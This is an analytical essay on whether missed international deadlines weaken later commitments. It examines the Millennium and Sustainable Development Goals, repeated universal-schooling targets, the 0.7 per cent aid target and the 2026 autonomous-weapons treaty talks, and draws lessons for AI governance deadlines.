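Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein (2010), in *How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured*, proposed judging the goals by whether progress had sped up. They argued that the goals were political commitments to do more about poverty and were not designed as planning targets. For each country and indicator, they took the earliest figure since 1990, one from between 2000 and 2003, and the latest, usually from about 2007. They checked whether the indicator had improved more per year in the second period than in the first.

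Progress mostly did not speed up after the goals were set. It sped up in more than half of countries on only five of the 24 indicators, and on two of those five the share was barely above half. Access to safe water had improved in 78 per cent of countries since 1990, but only 34 per cent had improved faster after the goals than before.

Their simple measure makes some countries look worse than they were. A country that cuts child deaths by a steady 5 per cent a year goes from 100 per 1,000 to about 60 in ten years, and to about 36 in the next ten. Its average annual improvement drops from 4 deaths per 1,000 to 2.4, so it counts as a slowdown. When Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein compared percentage falls instead, the share of countries that had sped up on child deaths rose from 32 to 51 per cent, but the share was only 44 per cent when compared with the longer trend since 1970.

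An earlier version of *How Should MDG Success and Failure be Judged* included rich countries, which had little room to improve, and its data stopped only a few years after the goals began. It acknowledged that it might be too soon to see an effect. The results were better in sub-Saharan Africa, where progress sped up in at least half of countries on 16 of the 24 indicators. The journal version (Fukuda-Parr, Greenstein and Stewart, 2013) concluded that African countries had outperformed the global average by this measure.

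### Faster progress in the poorest countries

McArthur and Rasmussen had data up to 2015 or close to it, limited their study to 154 developing countries, and left out countries that had already nearly reached a target. They measured falls in death rates as percentages. All their data come from official sources. McArthur had earlier managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised on how to achieve the goals, as they disclose.

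Their main finding is that progress on health sped up in the poorest countries and seldom elsewhere. Child deaths fell faster after 2000 than in the 1990s in 56 of the 65 low-income countries, but in only 38 of the 89 middle-income ones. In the average low-income country, the yearly fall in child deaths went from 2.0 per cent in the 1990s to 4.3 per cent, a highly statistically significant change. The average pace barely changed in middle-income countries, and in Latin America and the Caribbean it slowed from 3.8 to 2.9 per cent, which was also statistically significant.

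To estimate extra lives saved, McArthur and Rasmussen projected each country's earlier trend to 2015 and compared the projected child and maternal deaths with the recorded ones. They did this twice, using the trends from 1990 to 2000 and from 1996 to 2001, so the table gives ranges, in millions.

| Region | Children under five, all causes | Mothers, in pregnancy or childbirth | HIV/AIDS | Tuberculosis | All four |
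|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.0 to 12.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 6.8 | about 0 | 14.1 to 19.9 |
| China | 0.9 to 1.9 | about 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| India | 1.0 to 1.9 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Other developing countries | −0.1 to 0.8 | under 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 to 3.7 |
| Total | 8.8 to 17.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 21.0 to 29.7 |

About two thirds of the extra lives saved were in Africa, so China and India did not drive the result, contrary to what sceptics of the goals had suggested. A later version of the study, summarised in Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, puts the total at 20.9 to 30.3 million. Meeting the child mortality target would have saved another 8.8 million.

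The estimates for HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis, the last two causes of death in the table, are weaker than those for the first two because there were too few figures from the 1990s to project a trend. For HIV/AIDS, McArthur and Rasmussen instead used an estimate of the deaths that drug treatment had prevented. For tuberculosis, they assumed that deaths would have stayed at their 2001 level. The two estimates account for 11.8 million lives, more than half of the lower total. They are good evidence that treatment saved people, but they can't show that progress departed from an earlier trend.

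Outside health, the results were mixed. Between 59 and 111 million more people completed primary school than earlier trends implied. But about 99 million fewer people had safe water in 2015 than if the 1990s pace had continued, even though the world met that target. Between 100 and 169 million more people were undernourished than under the earlier trends, because progress slowed in some very populous countries, including India and China, while it sped up in the average country. The pace of change for forests and protected land stayed about the same.

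### Had progress already sped up by 2000?

If progress sped up before the declaration, the declaration didn't cause the speed-up. In a 2013 study that McArthur and Rasmussen discuss, Howard Friedman looked for the year in which the trend in each of 19 indicators changed. The only clear improvement after 2000 was in debt relief. Progress had sped up earlier on about a third of the indicators, including child mortality, and had not changed pace on about half.

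McArthur and Rasmussen reply that the year of a turning point is the wrong thing to look for. Progress on child deaths in the poorest countries was slowest in the mid-1990s, so any recovery would put the turning point before 2000, without showing how fast progress later became or how long it lasted. By their figures, progress in low-income countries averaged 1.7 per cent a year from 1975 to 2000 and 3.7 per cent from 2000 to 2015, so the later pace was more than a rebound from a bad decade.

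They also object to Friedman's measure for HIV, the share of people infected, which put the turning point in 1997. Treatment keeps infected people alive, so it can raise that share even as deaths fall. The first large international treatment fund began only in 2001 and made its first grants in 2003.

McArthur and Rasmussen's findings are closer to Friedman's than this exchange suggests. When McArthur and Rasmussen move their baseline from the whole 1990s to 1996–2001, their estimate of children's lives saved drops from 17.3 million to 8.8 million. Roughly half of the gain therefore depends on including the early 1990s, when progress was poor, in the baseline. The remaining gain is mostly in Africa. Friedman did not examine maternal deaths, undernourishment or primary school completion, on which many low-income countries made faster progress.

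An early start does not rule out an effect from targets in general, because rich donor countries had adopted the same child mortality target through an OECD committee in 1996, and many of the other goals came from UN summits in the 1990s. Friedman found that indicators outside the goals had hardly changed pace. The campaigns of the 1990s may have begun to work, or officials may have chosen goals on which progress was already speeding up.

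### What the goals can take credit for

The goals deserve credit for progress only if they changed what donors or governments did and those changes improved people's lives. Kenny and Sumner (2011), in *More Money or More Development*, looked for evidence of both and found evidence of changed behavior mostly among donors.

Aid stagnated in the 1990s, then rose from 72 billion dollars in 2000 to 128 billion in 2009. Aid to sub-Saharan Africa more than tripled, and more of the aid went to health, education and other social services. Even critics of the goals accept that they helped to increase aid. In an interview with the Center for Global Development (2010), Todd Moss called them "tremendously successful at getting the aid budget up". As a share of rich countries' income, though, aid in 2009 was no higher than in 1991.

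Policy in developing countries changed less. Kenny and Sumner found no clear rise in the share of national income that governments spent on health and education. This spending matters more than aid, since low-income countries spent about $41 per person on the two areas combined, while donors spent about $7.50. World Bank ratings of the poorer countries' policies hardly changed between 2005 and 2009.

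Kenny and Sumner then used data from 1970 to 2000 to predict how far each country would progress by 2008 or 2009 from where it started the decade. About 68 per cent of developing countries beat the prediction for primary school completion, 51 per cent for child deaths and 33 per cent for maternal deaths. By then, annual aid had risen by about 50 billion dollars, roughly what earlier studies had estimated it would cost to meet all the goals. The modest results suggest that those studies overestimated what aid could achieve.

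Donors' effect on results is clearest for vaccination. Coverage in low-income countries stagnated in the 1990s and rose after 2000, when donors set up a global fund for vaccines. Progress on HIV treatment is harder to credit to the goals. Much of the money came from a programme launched by a US administration that Kenny and Sumner describe as having "no love for the MDGs", and the original target covered the spread of the disease but did not mention treatment.

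Economic growth is another possible explanation. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 0.2 per cent a year from 1991 to 2002 and grew by 3 per cent a year from 2003 to 2008, according to Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein. McArthur and Rasmussen did not test whether growth caused the faster progress, but they point out that anyone who credits growth must explain why school completion sped up while access to water stayed almost unchanged.

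No country was exempt from the goals, so there is no comparison group. Kenny and Sumner conclude that nobody can say with certainty what the goals achieved. They add that the evidence is also compatible with the goals having prevented a slowdown.

### Fast progress that counted as failure

In 2010 the UN announced that no country in sub-Saharan Africa was on course to achieve all the goals by 2015. Easterly had already objected to such statements in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa* (2009). He argued that arbitrary choices in defining the targets made Africa less likely to reach them, even when it was progressing at least as fast as other regions had.

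One of those choices was to state several targets as percentage cuts. Wood (2013), in *Why the MDGs are both too ambitious and not ambitious enough*, quotes an example from Jan Vandemoortele, who co-chaired the UN group that compiled the goals. Cutting child deaths from 250 to 200 per 1,000 saves ten times as many children per 1,000 as cutting them from 10 to 5, but it is a 20 per cent reduction rather than a 50 per cent one.

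Targets that everyone must reach in full have a similar bias, because the countries furthest behind have the furthest to go. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein report a calculation by Michael Clemens about 38 countries where fewer than 80 per cent of children were enrolled in primary school. Each would have needed faster progress than any country with records since 1960 had achieved to reach even 95 per cent by 2015.

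Vandemoortele replies that the goals were global. Their drafters had set them by extending worldwide trends to 2015 and never meant each country to meet every target. On this view, officials were wrong to grade countries as on or off track.

The reply is right that requiring every country to halve poverty demands much more than halving it worldwide, since a global halving allows some countries to fall short if others do better. Kenny and Sumner found that countries on track to halve undernourishment would, at their average pace, cut it by 65 per cent. But the reply doesn't fit the record well. In 2001 Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, said it was "crucial" that the goals become national ones, and the donors' committee had set its child mortality target for individual countries as well as for the world. Primary schooling could also be universal only if every country achieved it.

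The official grades therefore hid faster progress in many countries that missed their targets. Only 12 of 48 African countries met the child mortality target, but about 90 per cent of the 48 had sped up their progress since 2000, according to research that McArthur and Rasmussen cite. The label "off track" also did not show that the target was very hard, and missing such a target reveals little about how serious a government is.

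In *The Trouble with the MDGs* (2005), Clemens, Kenny and Moss warned that apparent failure to meet the goals could do lasting harm by weakening support for aid in rich countries and for reform in poor ones. That prediction can be tested against what governments promised and did after 2015.

### What a missed date can have achieved

The world missed the child mortality target, but by the lowest estimate, 8.8 million more children had survived by the deadline than earlier trends implied. The goals may have caused all, some or none of that gain. Their most plausible contribution was through aid, which rose after governments agreed on the goals and which paid for vaccines that had visible results.

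None of these studies separates the effect of the date from that of the rest of the package, which also included priorities, numerical targets and regular progress reports. One test would be whether countries hurried as 2015 approached, as bargainers do before a deadline. These studies can't show this because McArthur and Rasmussen averaged the whole period after 2000, and the other studies' data end by 2010.

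The date alone cannot explain much, because most of the targets shared it and their results differed widely. McArthur and Rasmussen suggest that institutions made the difference. Global health gained new funds, private donors and large public budgets during these years, whereas it was unclear which organisation was responsible for sanitation. An AI treaty deadline with no budget behind it, and no body assigned to draft the text, is more like the sanitation target than the vaccination drive.

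A history of failed promises did not prevent progress either. International meetings set the goal of universal primary education eight times between 1934 and 1995 and again in 2000, and governments missed it each time. But the average African country's primary completion rate rose by 1.6 percentage points a year after 2000, compared with 0.3 points a year in the 1990s. Diplomats who ask for an AI treaty again after a missed deadline may find that few people believe them, but money or staff that come with the new deadline could matter more than the earlier failures.

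## What countries did after missing development goals

In September 2015, when they were about to miss many of the targets under their eight existing development goals, UN members adopted 17 new goals with 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. The longer list is weak evidence against the warning by Clemens, Kenny and Moss that apparent failure could weaken support for aid and reform. The new goals are not legally binding, and a government could vote for all of them without changing its budget. Any damage from the missed targets is more likely to appear in what governments spent and organised afterwards than in what they promised.

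### A longer list of promises

As written, the 2030 goals are stronger than the ones they replaced. They aim to end extreme poverty rather than halve it, and their schooling target covers secondary as well as primary education. Rich countries are also supposed to meet the new targets, whereas most of the old ones applied to developing countries.

Measurement of the Sustainable Development Goals has not kept up with their ambition. According to the United Nations' *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026), only 139 of the 169 targets have trend data, so after more than a decade nobody can say whether the world is getting closer to the other 30.

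Progress on the measurable targets is slow. UNRIC's *SDGs*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre, reports that 36 per cent of the roughly 140 targets are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are progressing too slowly and 15 per cent are going backwards. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN-backed research body, expects countries to reach 16 per cent of the targets by the deadline, according to WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026). As with the first goals, there have been large gains despite the poor scores, with nearly a billion more people gaining access to safe drinking water since 2015.

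The decision to adopt a longer list could mean that governments still believed in the goals, or that signing had no consequences for them. In *The Long Walk to School*, Clemens (2004) considered why governments kept renewing education goals they had always missed. Clemens thought the least plausible explanation was that policymakers did not know how slowly schooling spreads. A better one was that rich governments could promise aid if poor ones showed commitment, while poor governments could promise universal schooling if the aid arrived. Neither could hold the other to account, so each got credit for the promise and had an excuse when it failed. Clemens also suggested that governments might use the goals to hide other aims, such as rewarding allies, and did not claim to know which explanation was right.

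If both sides expect to have an excuse, a missed date does little harm, because few people believed the promise to begin with. Both sides can then keep the goal indefinitely without working harder to meet it. AI commitments could follow the same pattern. A company can offer to slow down if governments make its rivals do the same, and a government can offer to regulate if other governments go first. Both offers are easy to repeat after each missed date.

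### How five governments responded to the first goals

*National MDG implementation* (Sarwar, 2015), a working paper for the British think tank the Overseas Development Institute, examined what Indonesia, Liberia, Mexico, Nigeria and Turkey had done about the 2015 goals. It relied mainly on interviews with officials and on government plans. Sarwar acknowledged that this evidence could not show whether the goals had caused any progress, but it did show when governments started to organise around them.

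Governments took about ten years to set up most of the bodies dedicated to the development goals. Until 2005, they did little more than help UN offices write the first progress reports. Over the next five years they collected more data, but most national plans still did not turn the goals into national targets. Most of the dedicated bodies appeared between 2010 and 2012.

| Country | Main body or step | Main motive | Record shortly before 2015 |
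|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Presidential envoy and decree, around 2010 | Regional leadership | Good, except on maternal deaths and gender equality |
| Mexico | Committee of ministries chaired by the president's office, 2010 | Regional leadership | Good, except on maternal deaths, tuberculosis and the environment |
| Turkey | New development ministry, 2011 | Joining the European Union | Good, except on gender equality and HIV |
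| Nigeria | Presidential office, around 2005, and quarterly committee, 2012 | Debt relief | On track for primary schooling, behind on most others |
| Liberia | Steering committee, 2008 | Aid | On track only for child deaths |

Sarwar offers two explanations for the delay. Governments already had plans and may have taken up the goals only when those plans came up for renewal. UN offices also began a programme in 2010 to speed up progress on lagging goals. The approaching deadline may have contributed too. An Indonesian official, Nindi Sitepu, told Sarwar that as 2015 approached the government realised it was behind on health, and its health budget then rose. This is one person's account, but it fits the deadline effect.

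Some of the activity was for show. Neither of the two Liberian officials Sarwar interviewed mentioned their country's steering committee, and Liberia's national plan for 2030, drafted in 2012, did not refer to the goals. Creditors cancelled 18 billion dollars of Nigeria's debt, and Nigeria agreed to spend the savings on the goals. Yemi Kale, the government's head of statistics, called the spending "mostly just cosmetic" and thought the goals had contributed very little in the areas that made progress. Nearly all of Mexico's anti-poverty programmes in this period had existed in some form since 2001, so the goals probably did not produce them.

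Sarwar's study appeared just before the deadline, so it cannot show how governments reacted to missing it. There are signs, though, that the prospect of missing it did not discourage them. Mexico's committee resumed work two months after a new president took office in December 2012, and the government planned to keep it for the 2030 goals. Turkey is a weaker example because the UN's office there, not the government, led the discussion of the next goals. Consultations on those goals drew 1,260 interested parties, whereas Turkey had hardly discussed the first goals in public.

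A poor record did not exclude countries from designing the next goals either. Liberia, which was on track for only one of the eight goals, co-chaired the UN panel on what should follow them. Amina Mohammed, who had run Nigeria's office for the goals, advised the UN secretary-general on the same question. Everyone could see that Liberia had been at war until 2003, so its record was weak evidence that its government was not serious about the goals.

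A better test of whether misses weaken later effort would compare countries that narrowly missed a target with countries that narrowly met it. A country that cut child deaths by 64 per cent and one that cut them by 68 per cent probably faced similar difficulties, but only the first missed the target of two thirds. If the first country's government then spent less on child health than the second's, being labelled a failure might be the reason. Comparing all the countries that missed with all those that succeeded would mostly compare poor countries with richer ones.

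### New language and old budgets after 2015

After 2015, governments again changed their language more readily than their spending. By 2022, 176 countries had presented voluntary reviews of their progress to the UN, and some had set up new units or committees, but there was little sign that they had moved substantial amounts of money. Governments tended to pursue the goals that matched their existing policies. Paraguay, for example, had adopted a national plan for 2030 a year before the UN adopted its goals, and never merged the two. South Africa's energy plan, adopted four years after the goals, projected that coal would still provide 59 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030.

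This weak response is not good evidence that missing the first goals weakened commitment to the second, because the response to the first goals was also weak. Those goals led to change mainly in countries with enough money, capable administrations and donor support. If the misses had weakened commitment, governments would have done less for the second set than they had done for the first at the same stage. Some seem to have moved faster, since they had units for the 2030 goals within six years, whereas the governments in Sarwar's study took about ten. Sarwar had thought a faster response possible, partly because countries had already worked on the first goals, but warned monitoring agencies to be realistic about how long visible progress would take.

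### Universal schooling, promised four times

Education provides a much longer record of missed dates than the two sets of UN goals do.

| Date | When governments set it | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Early 1960s | Universal primary education, at regional meetings of education ministers |
| 2000 | 1990 | Universal primary education, at a world conference |
| 2015 | 2000 | Every child completes primary school |
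| 2030 | 2015 | Every child completes free primary and secondary school |

The promise became more ambitious after it had failed three times, but the effort behind it did not always grow. Clemens describes proposals in the 1950s and 1960s for an international education fund, which governments negotiated for years but never created. When the 1980 deadline became unrealistic, officials blamed a lack of money and political will, then set a new deadline. They gave much the same reasons when they missed that one.

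Clemens argues that the dates were impossible whatever governments did. He found that the share of primary-age children in school follows nearly the same curve everywhere:

share in school = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (t − b)))

Here t is the year, b is the year in which half the children are in school, and a is the speed of the change. With a at about 0.04 for every country and a separate b for each, the curve accounts for roughly 90 per cent of the variation in enrolment from 1960 to 2000. A typical country needed 22 years to go from 50 to 70 per cent enrolment, and 58 to go from 50 to 90. Before 1914, today's rich countries took about 41 years to go from three quarters to nine tenths of the highest level of enrolment, compared with 28 years for a typical country after 1960.

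By this formula, a country with 80 per cent of its children in school in 2003 would reach 86 per cent by 2015 and 95 per cent in about 2044. To reach 95 per cent by 2015, it would have needed to progress more than three times as fast as the typical country. Missing such a target is almost no evidence of how serious a government was, which may help explain why the misses did so little to discredit the next promise.

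Spending seemed to make little difference to the pace. Clemens estimates that if a typical country's income per person fell from $4,380 to $3,060, it would have to raise public spending on education from 4 to 11.3 per cent of national income to keep the same pace. Even that figure is optimistic, because the estimated effect of spending was not statistically significant.

Some governments raised enrolment quickly, but school quality fell. Uganda abolished most primary school fees, and enrolment nearly doubled between 1996 and 1999. The number of pupils per teacher rose from 35 to 60, and the share of third-year pupils with a satisfactory score in spoken English fell from 92 to 56 per cent. An AI company could similarly meet a deadline for a safety framework by publishing a much less thorough one than it had intended.

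Clemens predicted in 2004 that officials would soon declare the 2015 education goals unreachable, blame a lack of money and political will again, and set new goals for 2030. He also expected enrolment to keep rising quickly, but that part of his prediction looks less certain. In 2026 UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counted 273 million children and young people out of school after a seventh yearly rise in a row, according to NE Herald's *273 million kids out of school!* (2026). Progress has slowed in most regions since 2015.

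This slowdown is consistent with erosion, but there are other possible explanations. Conflict and population growth caused part of the rise, and the total includes children of secondary school age. UNESCO (2026) notes that revised population estimates also affect the count. Clemens's curve would flatten anyway as countries approached full enrolment.

Some people doubted from the start that the new targets would be met by 2030. In an April 2015 interview published by WOSU (2015), a public broadcaster in Ohio, the interviewee put the chance at "probably zero to nil", but still thought that targets encouraged governments to go further with reforms than they otherwise would.

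#### Targets that countries set for themselves

Clemens recommended goals based on what each country could plausibly achieve. Niger, for instance, would have aimed to have 45 per cent of children in primary school by 2015, an ambitious goal given how fast other countries had progressed. UNESCO has taken a similar approach since 2019, helping governments set their own benchmarks for eight education indicators. Østtveit and Antoninis (2026) report in *Benchmarking transforms a global goal into tangible national commitments* that 170 countries have now set them. Both run UNESCO bodies that lead the process, so they have an interest in its success. They argue that the benchmarks shift attention from whether every country will reach the same target to whether governments will keep their own commitments.

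Many governments have so far missed their 2025 education targets. On average, countries were 7 percentage points short for trained pre-primary teachers, 9 points short for participation in early childhood education and 11 points short for reading at the end of primary school, according to EENET's *2025 SDG 4 Scorecard progress report on national benchmarks*, a summary of UNESCO's findings. The pandemic probably explains much of the shortfall in early childhood education, and the reading data are incomplete.

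A government should lose more credibility by missing a benchmark than by missing a universal target, because it chose the benchmark itself and presumably thought it could reach it. The benchmarks are less ambitious than the global goal but more precise, so a parent or a journalist can compare a country's results with its own figure. AI companies could similarly replace a shared promise to "manage severe risks" with a dated list of tests that each company chooses for itself.

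### The aid target of 0.7 per cent

Rich countries have their own target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. In 1969 a commission under Lester Pearson, a former prime minister of Canada, recommended that they reach it by 1975, and by 1980 at the latest. *Ghost of 0.7%* (Clemens and Moss, 2005) traced the figure to a compromise among the commission's staff. A target of 0.6 per cent seemed too modest because aid had already reached 0.54 per cent in 1961.

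In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the 0.7 per cent target but weakened the promise, saying only that each rich country would "exert its best efforts" to reach it by the middle of the decade. In the United States, an internal Nixon administration memorandum suggested supporting a target in principle but refusing to accept a deadline, and the president committed to neither.

The OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target* describes the target as first agreed in 1970 and repeatedly endorsed since. Clemens and Moss object that governments had only agreed to move towards it. They found that before 2005 no government had promised in any of these international forums to reach it. Campaigners nevertheless came to treat it as a broken promise, and Oxfam called it "long-promised". People remembered a firmer deadline than governments had agreed to, whereas on autonomous weapons they remembered a looser one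 than Guterres had set.

In 2005, thirty years after the original date passed, Britain, France, Finland, Ireland, Belgium and Spain made a stronger commitment, each promising to reach 0.7 per cent by 2015. Britain met the target from 2013 to 2020, then cut its aid. In 2025 none of the six met it. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden did, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), and all four had done so before the 2005 pledges.

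The table shows aid from the main donor countries as a share of their national income. The projections come from the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026). They use a slightly different accounting method, which would put the 2025 figure at 0.25.

| Year | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.54% |
| 2024 | 0.34% |
| 2025 | 0.26% |
| 2026 (projected) | 0.23% |
| 2028 (projected) | 0.21% |

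Donors gave about 174 billion dollars in 2025. If they had met the target of 0.7 per cent of national income, they would have given about 470 billion. Aid is now a smaller share of rich countries' income than it was before the target existed, even though their governments have endorsed the target for more than fifty years.

#### Did the missed goals cause the cuts?

Aid fell by 23.1 per cent after inflation in 2025, the largest fall on record. The timing and distribution of the cuts suggest that missed goals were not the main cause, despite the warning that failure would weaken support for aid. The United States, which never accepted the 0.7 per cent target, accounted for three quarters of the fall. The OECD attributes the donors' decisions to pressure on budgets, defence spending and domestic priorities. If disappointment with the 2015 results had been the main cause, the cuts should have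 come soon after 2015, but aid rose by about a third between 2019 and 2023 as donors responded to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

Slower damage is harder to rule out. Years of discouraging reports may have left fewer people willing to defend aid when governments looked for savings. Aid totals cannot show whether this happened, but a survey that asked the same voters about the goals and about aid before and after 2015 might.

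Aid totals show that the second set of goals brought no lasting increase in money. Aid grew strongly after governments adopted the first set, though partly because it was recovering from a stagnant decade. In 2025, ten years after they adopted the second set, aid was back at its 2015 level.

The poorest countries are losing the most aid. The OECD projects that direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa will fall in 2026 to its lowest level since the early 2000s, and that aid for health will be 29 to 46 per cent lower than in 2024. The goals remain in place, but much of the funding that made them useful is gone. The first goals most plausibly saved lives through aid for vaccines.

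### Planning for after 2030

UN officials still treat the 2030 goals as achievable in part, but they warn that unmet financing commitments "risk putting many SDG targets beyond reach", according to IISD's *Secretary-General's SDG Progress Report Urges Building on Proven Successes* (2026). Most UN members remain committed to the goals, but the Sustainable Development Solutions Network reports that the United States now actively opposes them. This reduces participation, one of the four measures of a later commitment, but it seems to result more from a change of government than from missed deadlines.

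In 2024 UN members agreed to discuss sustainable development beyond 2030 at a summit in September 2027. The *Global Education Monitoring Report* (2026) is the first of three editions that UNESCO intends partly to inform the debate on education after 2030. Officials may therefore set a fifth deadline for universal schooling before the fourth, in 2030, has passed.

UN agencies employ people to measure progress on the development goals, report on it and draft the next set, so a new promise tends to follow an old one whether or not anybody believed it. Most AI deadlines lack this support. The 2026 deadline for AI red lines came from campaign groups that depend on volunteers and donations, and if they give up, nobody else has a duty to set another date. AI commitments could therefore prove more fragile after a miss than the development goals have been. The autonomous weapons talks are closer to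 the development goals because states have already scheduled more meetings, but the history of the schooling and aid targets suggests that such talks can continue for decades without much more effort from the governments taking part.

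## Treaty deadlines for AI: autonomous weapons and red lines

Guterres set the 2026 date for autonomous weapons in July 2023, in the United Nations policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace*. He asked for a finished treaty by then that would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

The confusion between finishing a treaty and starting talks probably began three months later, in October 2023, when Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked world leaders to launch negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026" (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Anyone who remembered only the request to launch negotiations would think the 2026 date was for starting talks.

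The demand also shrank as the date approached, until even the treaty's supporters were hoping only for negotiations to start. The ICRC (2025) urged states to start negotiating "as soon as possible in 2026". The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) presented the November 2026 conference as a chance to launch negotiations. If "by 2026" means by the end of the year, a few weeks remain, but states have just given themselves until 2028 to reach a weaker result.

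### A convention that any member can block

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. Its 128 parties add rules for particular weapons through protocols. They have adopted five protocols, including one on blinding lasers, and the most recent dates from 2003.

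The consensus rule covers procedure as well as treaties, so one state can hold up even a meeting's agenda. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, so the whole meeting had to be informal (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

The talks had stalled before anyone proposed the 2026 date. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, states declined to launch treaty negotiations and agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021).

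In November 2023, six weeks after the joint appeal, the parties gave a group of government experts a new mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group would meet for ten days a year and report to the next review conference, in November 2026. States were therefore unlikely to decide on negotiations before 2026, the year in which Guterres wanted a finished treaty.

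Campaigners immediately saw signs that states would miss the 2026 treaty deadline, three years before it fell. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticized states for committing to work until 2026 without negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that states would have to negotiate in a different forum to meet the deadline.

### Three years of preparation

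Stop Killer Robots reports that the experts also had a softer target of their own, to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". They missed it, and adopted their report and the set of elements on 4 September 2026, in the last session their mandate allowed, according to a United Nations transcript. This timing resembles the laboratory evidence that bargainers settle just before a deadline that really ends the bargaining.

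The result was weaker than most states wanted. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that US and Russian representatives deleted or diluted widely supported provisions. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and has covered the talks in the most detail.

Support for a treaty grew over these three years, at least on paper. The first figure in the table comes from Stop Killer Robots (2023), and the campaign's latest total comes from *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The figures for states ready to negotiate come from Stop Killer Robots and from Stop Killer Robots (2026).

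| Measure of support | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| States that favour a binding instrument | 90 (July 2023) | 130 (November 2026) |
| States ready to negotiate on the experts' draft | 42 (September 2025) | More than 70 (August 2026) |
| Votes for the yearly UN resolution | 161 (2024) | 163 (2026) |

The resolutions became more demanding, while the number of votes in favour hardly changed, dipping to 156 in 2025. That year the UN General Assembly asked the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 resolution called on them to "advance to negotiations" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained.

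Two proposals for negotiations followed the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama suggested 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol before the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested allowing an extra year, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 in 2028. That total of 30 days was the same as the experts had been given over the previous three years.

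### The November conference

The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) predicted both countries' objections on the opening day, 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda that day, and the talks went ahead informally to get around its veto. Stanciuc reported that the United States then proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines.

Earlier in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was then scaled back.

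| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", with both the verb and the type of document in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
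| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The final text, adopted on 21 November, keeps Schialer's date but not his protocol. It gives the experts a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide whether it is binding only after it has been drafted.

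The deadline worked against the states that wanted a treaty. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia and the United States could accept no agreement, so the deadline gave them no reason to concede.

Russia's veto may also have hidden other states' objections. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. By the campaign's count, only about a dozen states oppose a treaty, but others could let Russia block one for them.

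#### Success, delay or failure

ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively. According to JURIST, a legal news service, Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, also defended the decision as progress after more than ten years of discussion and said the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible.

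Campaigners saw the decision as mostly a delay. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on technological risks, objected that states had agreed only to a 14th year of talks. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate them.

The objecting states disputed the need for new law, and more time may not settle that. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks should also respect states' defence interests.

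The word "elaborate" in the Geneva text is less damaging than campaigners implied. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. The better reason to expect little from the Geneva text is that it gives every state a veto over the result and, unlike the cybercrime mandate, does not specify what that result should be.

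### What the 2026 date achieved

Guterres's date does not explain the timing of the decision. The convention's last two review conferences were in 2021 and 2026, and the experts' mandate ended at the second one. States would have had to decide in November 2026 what to do next even if he had never named a year.

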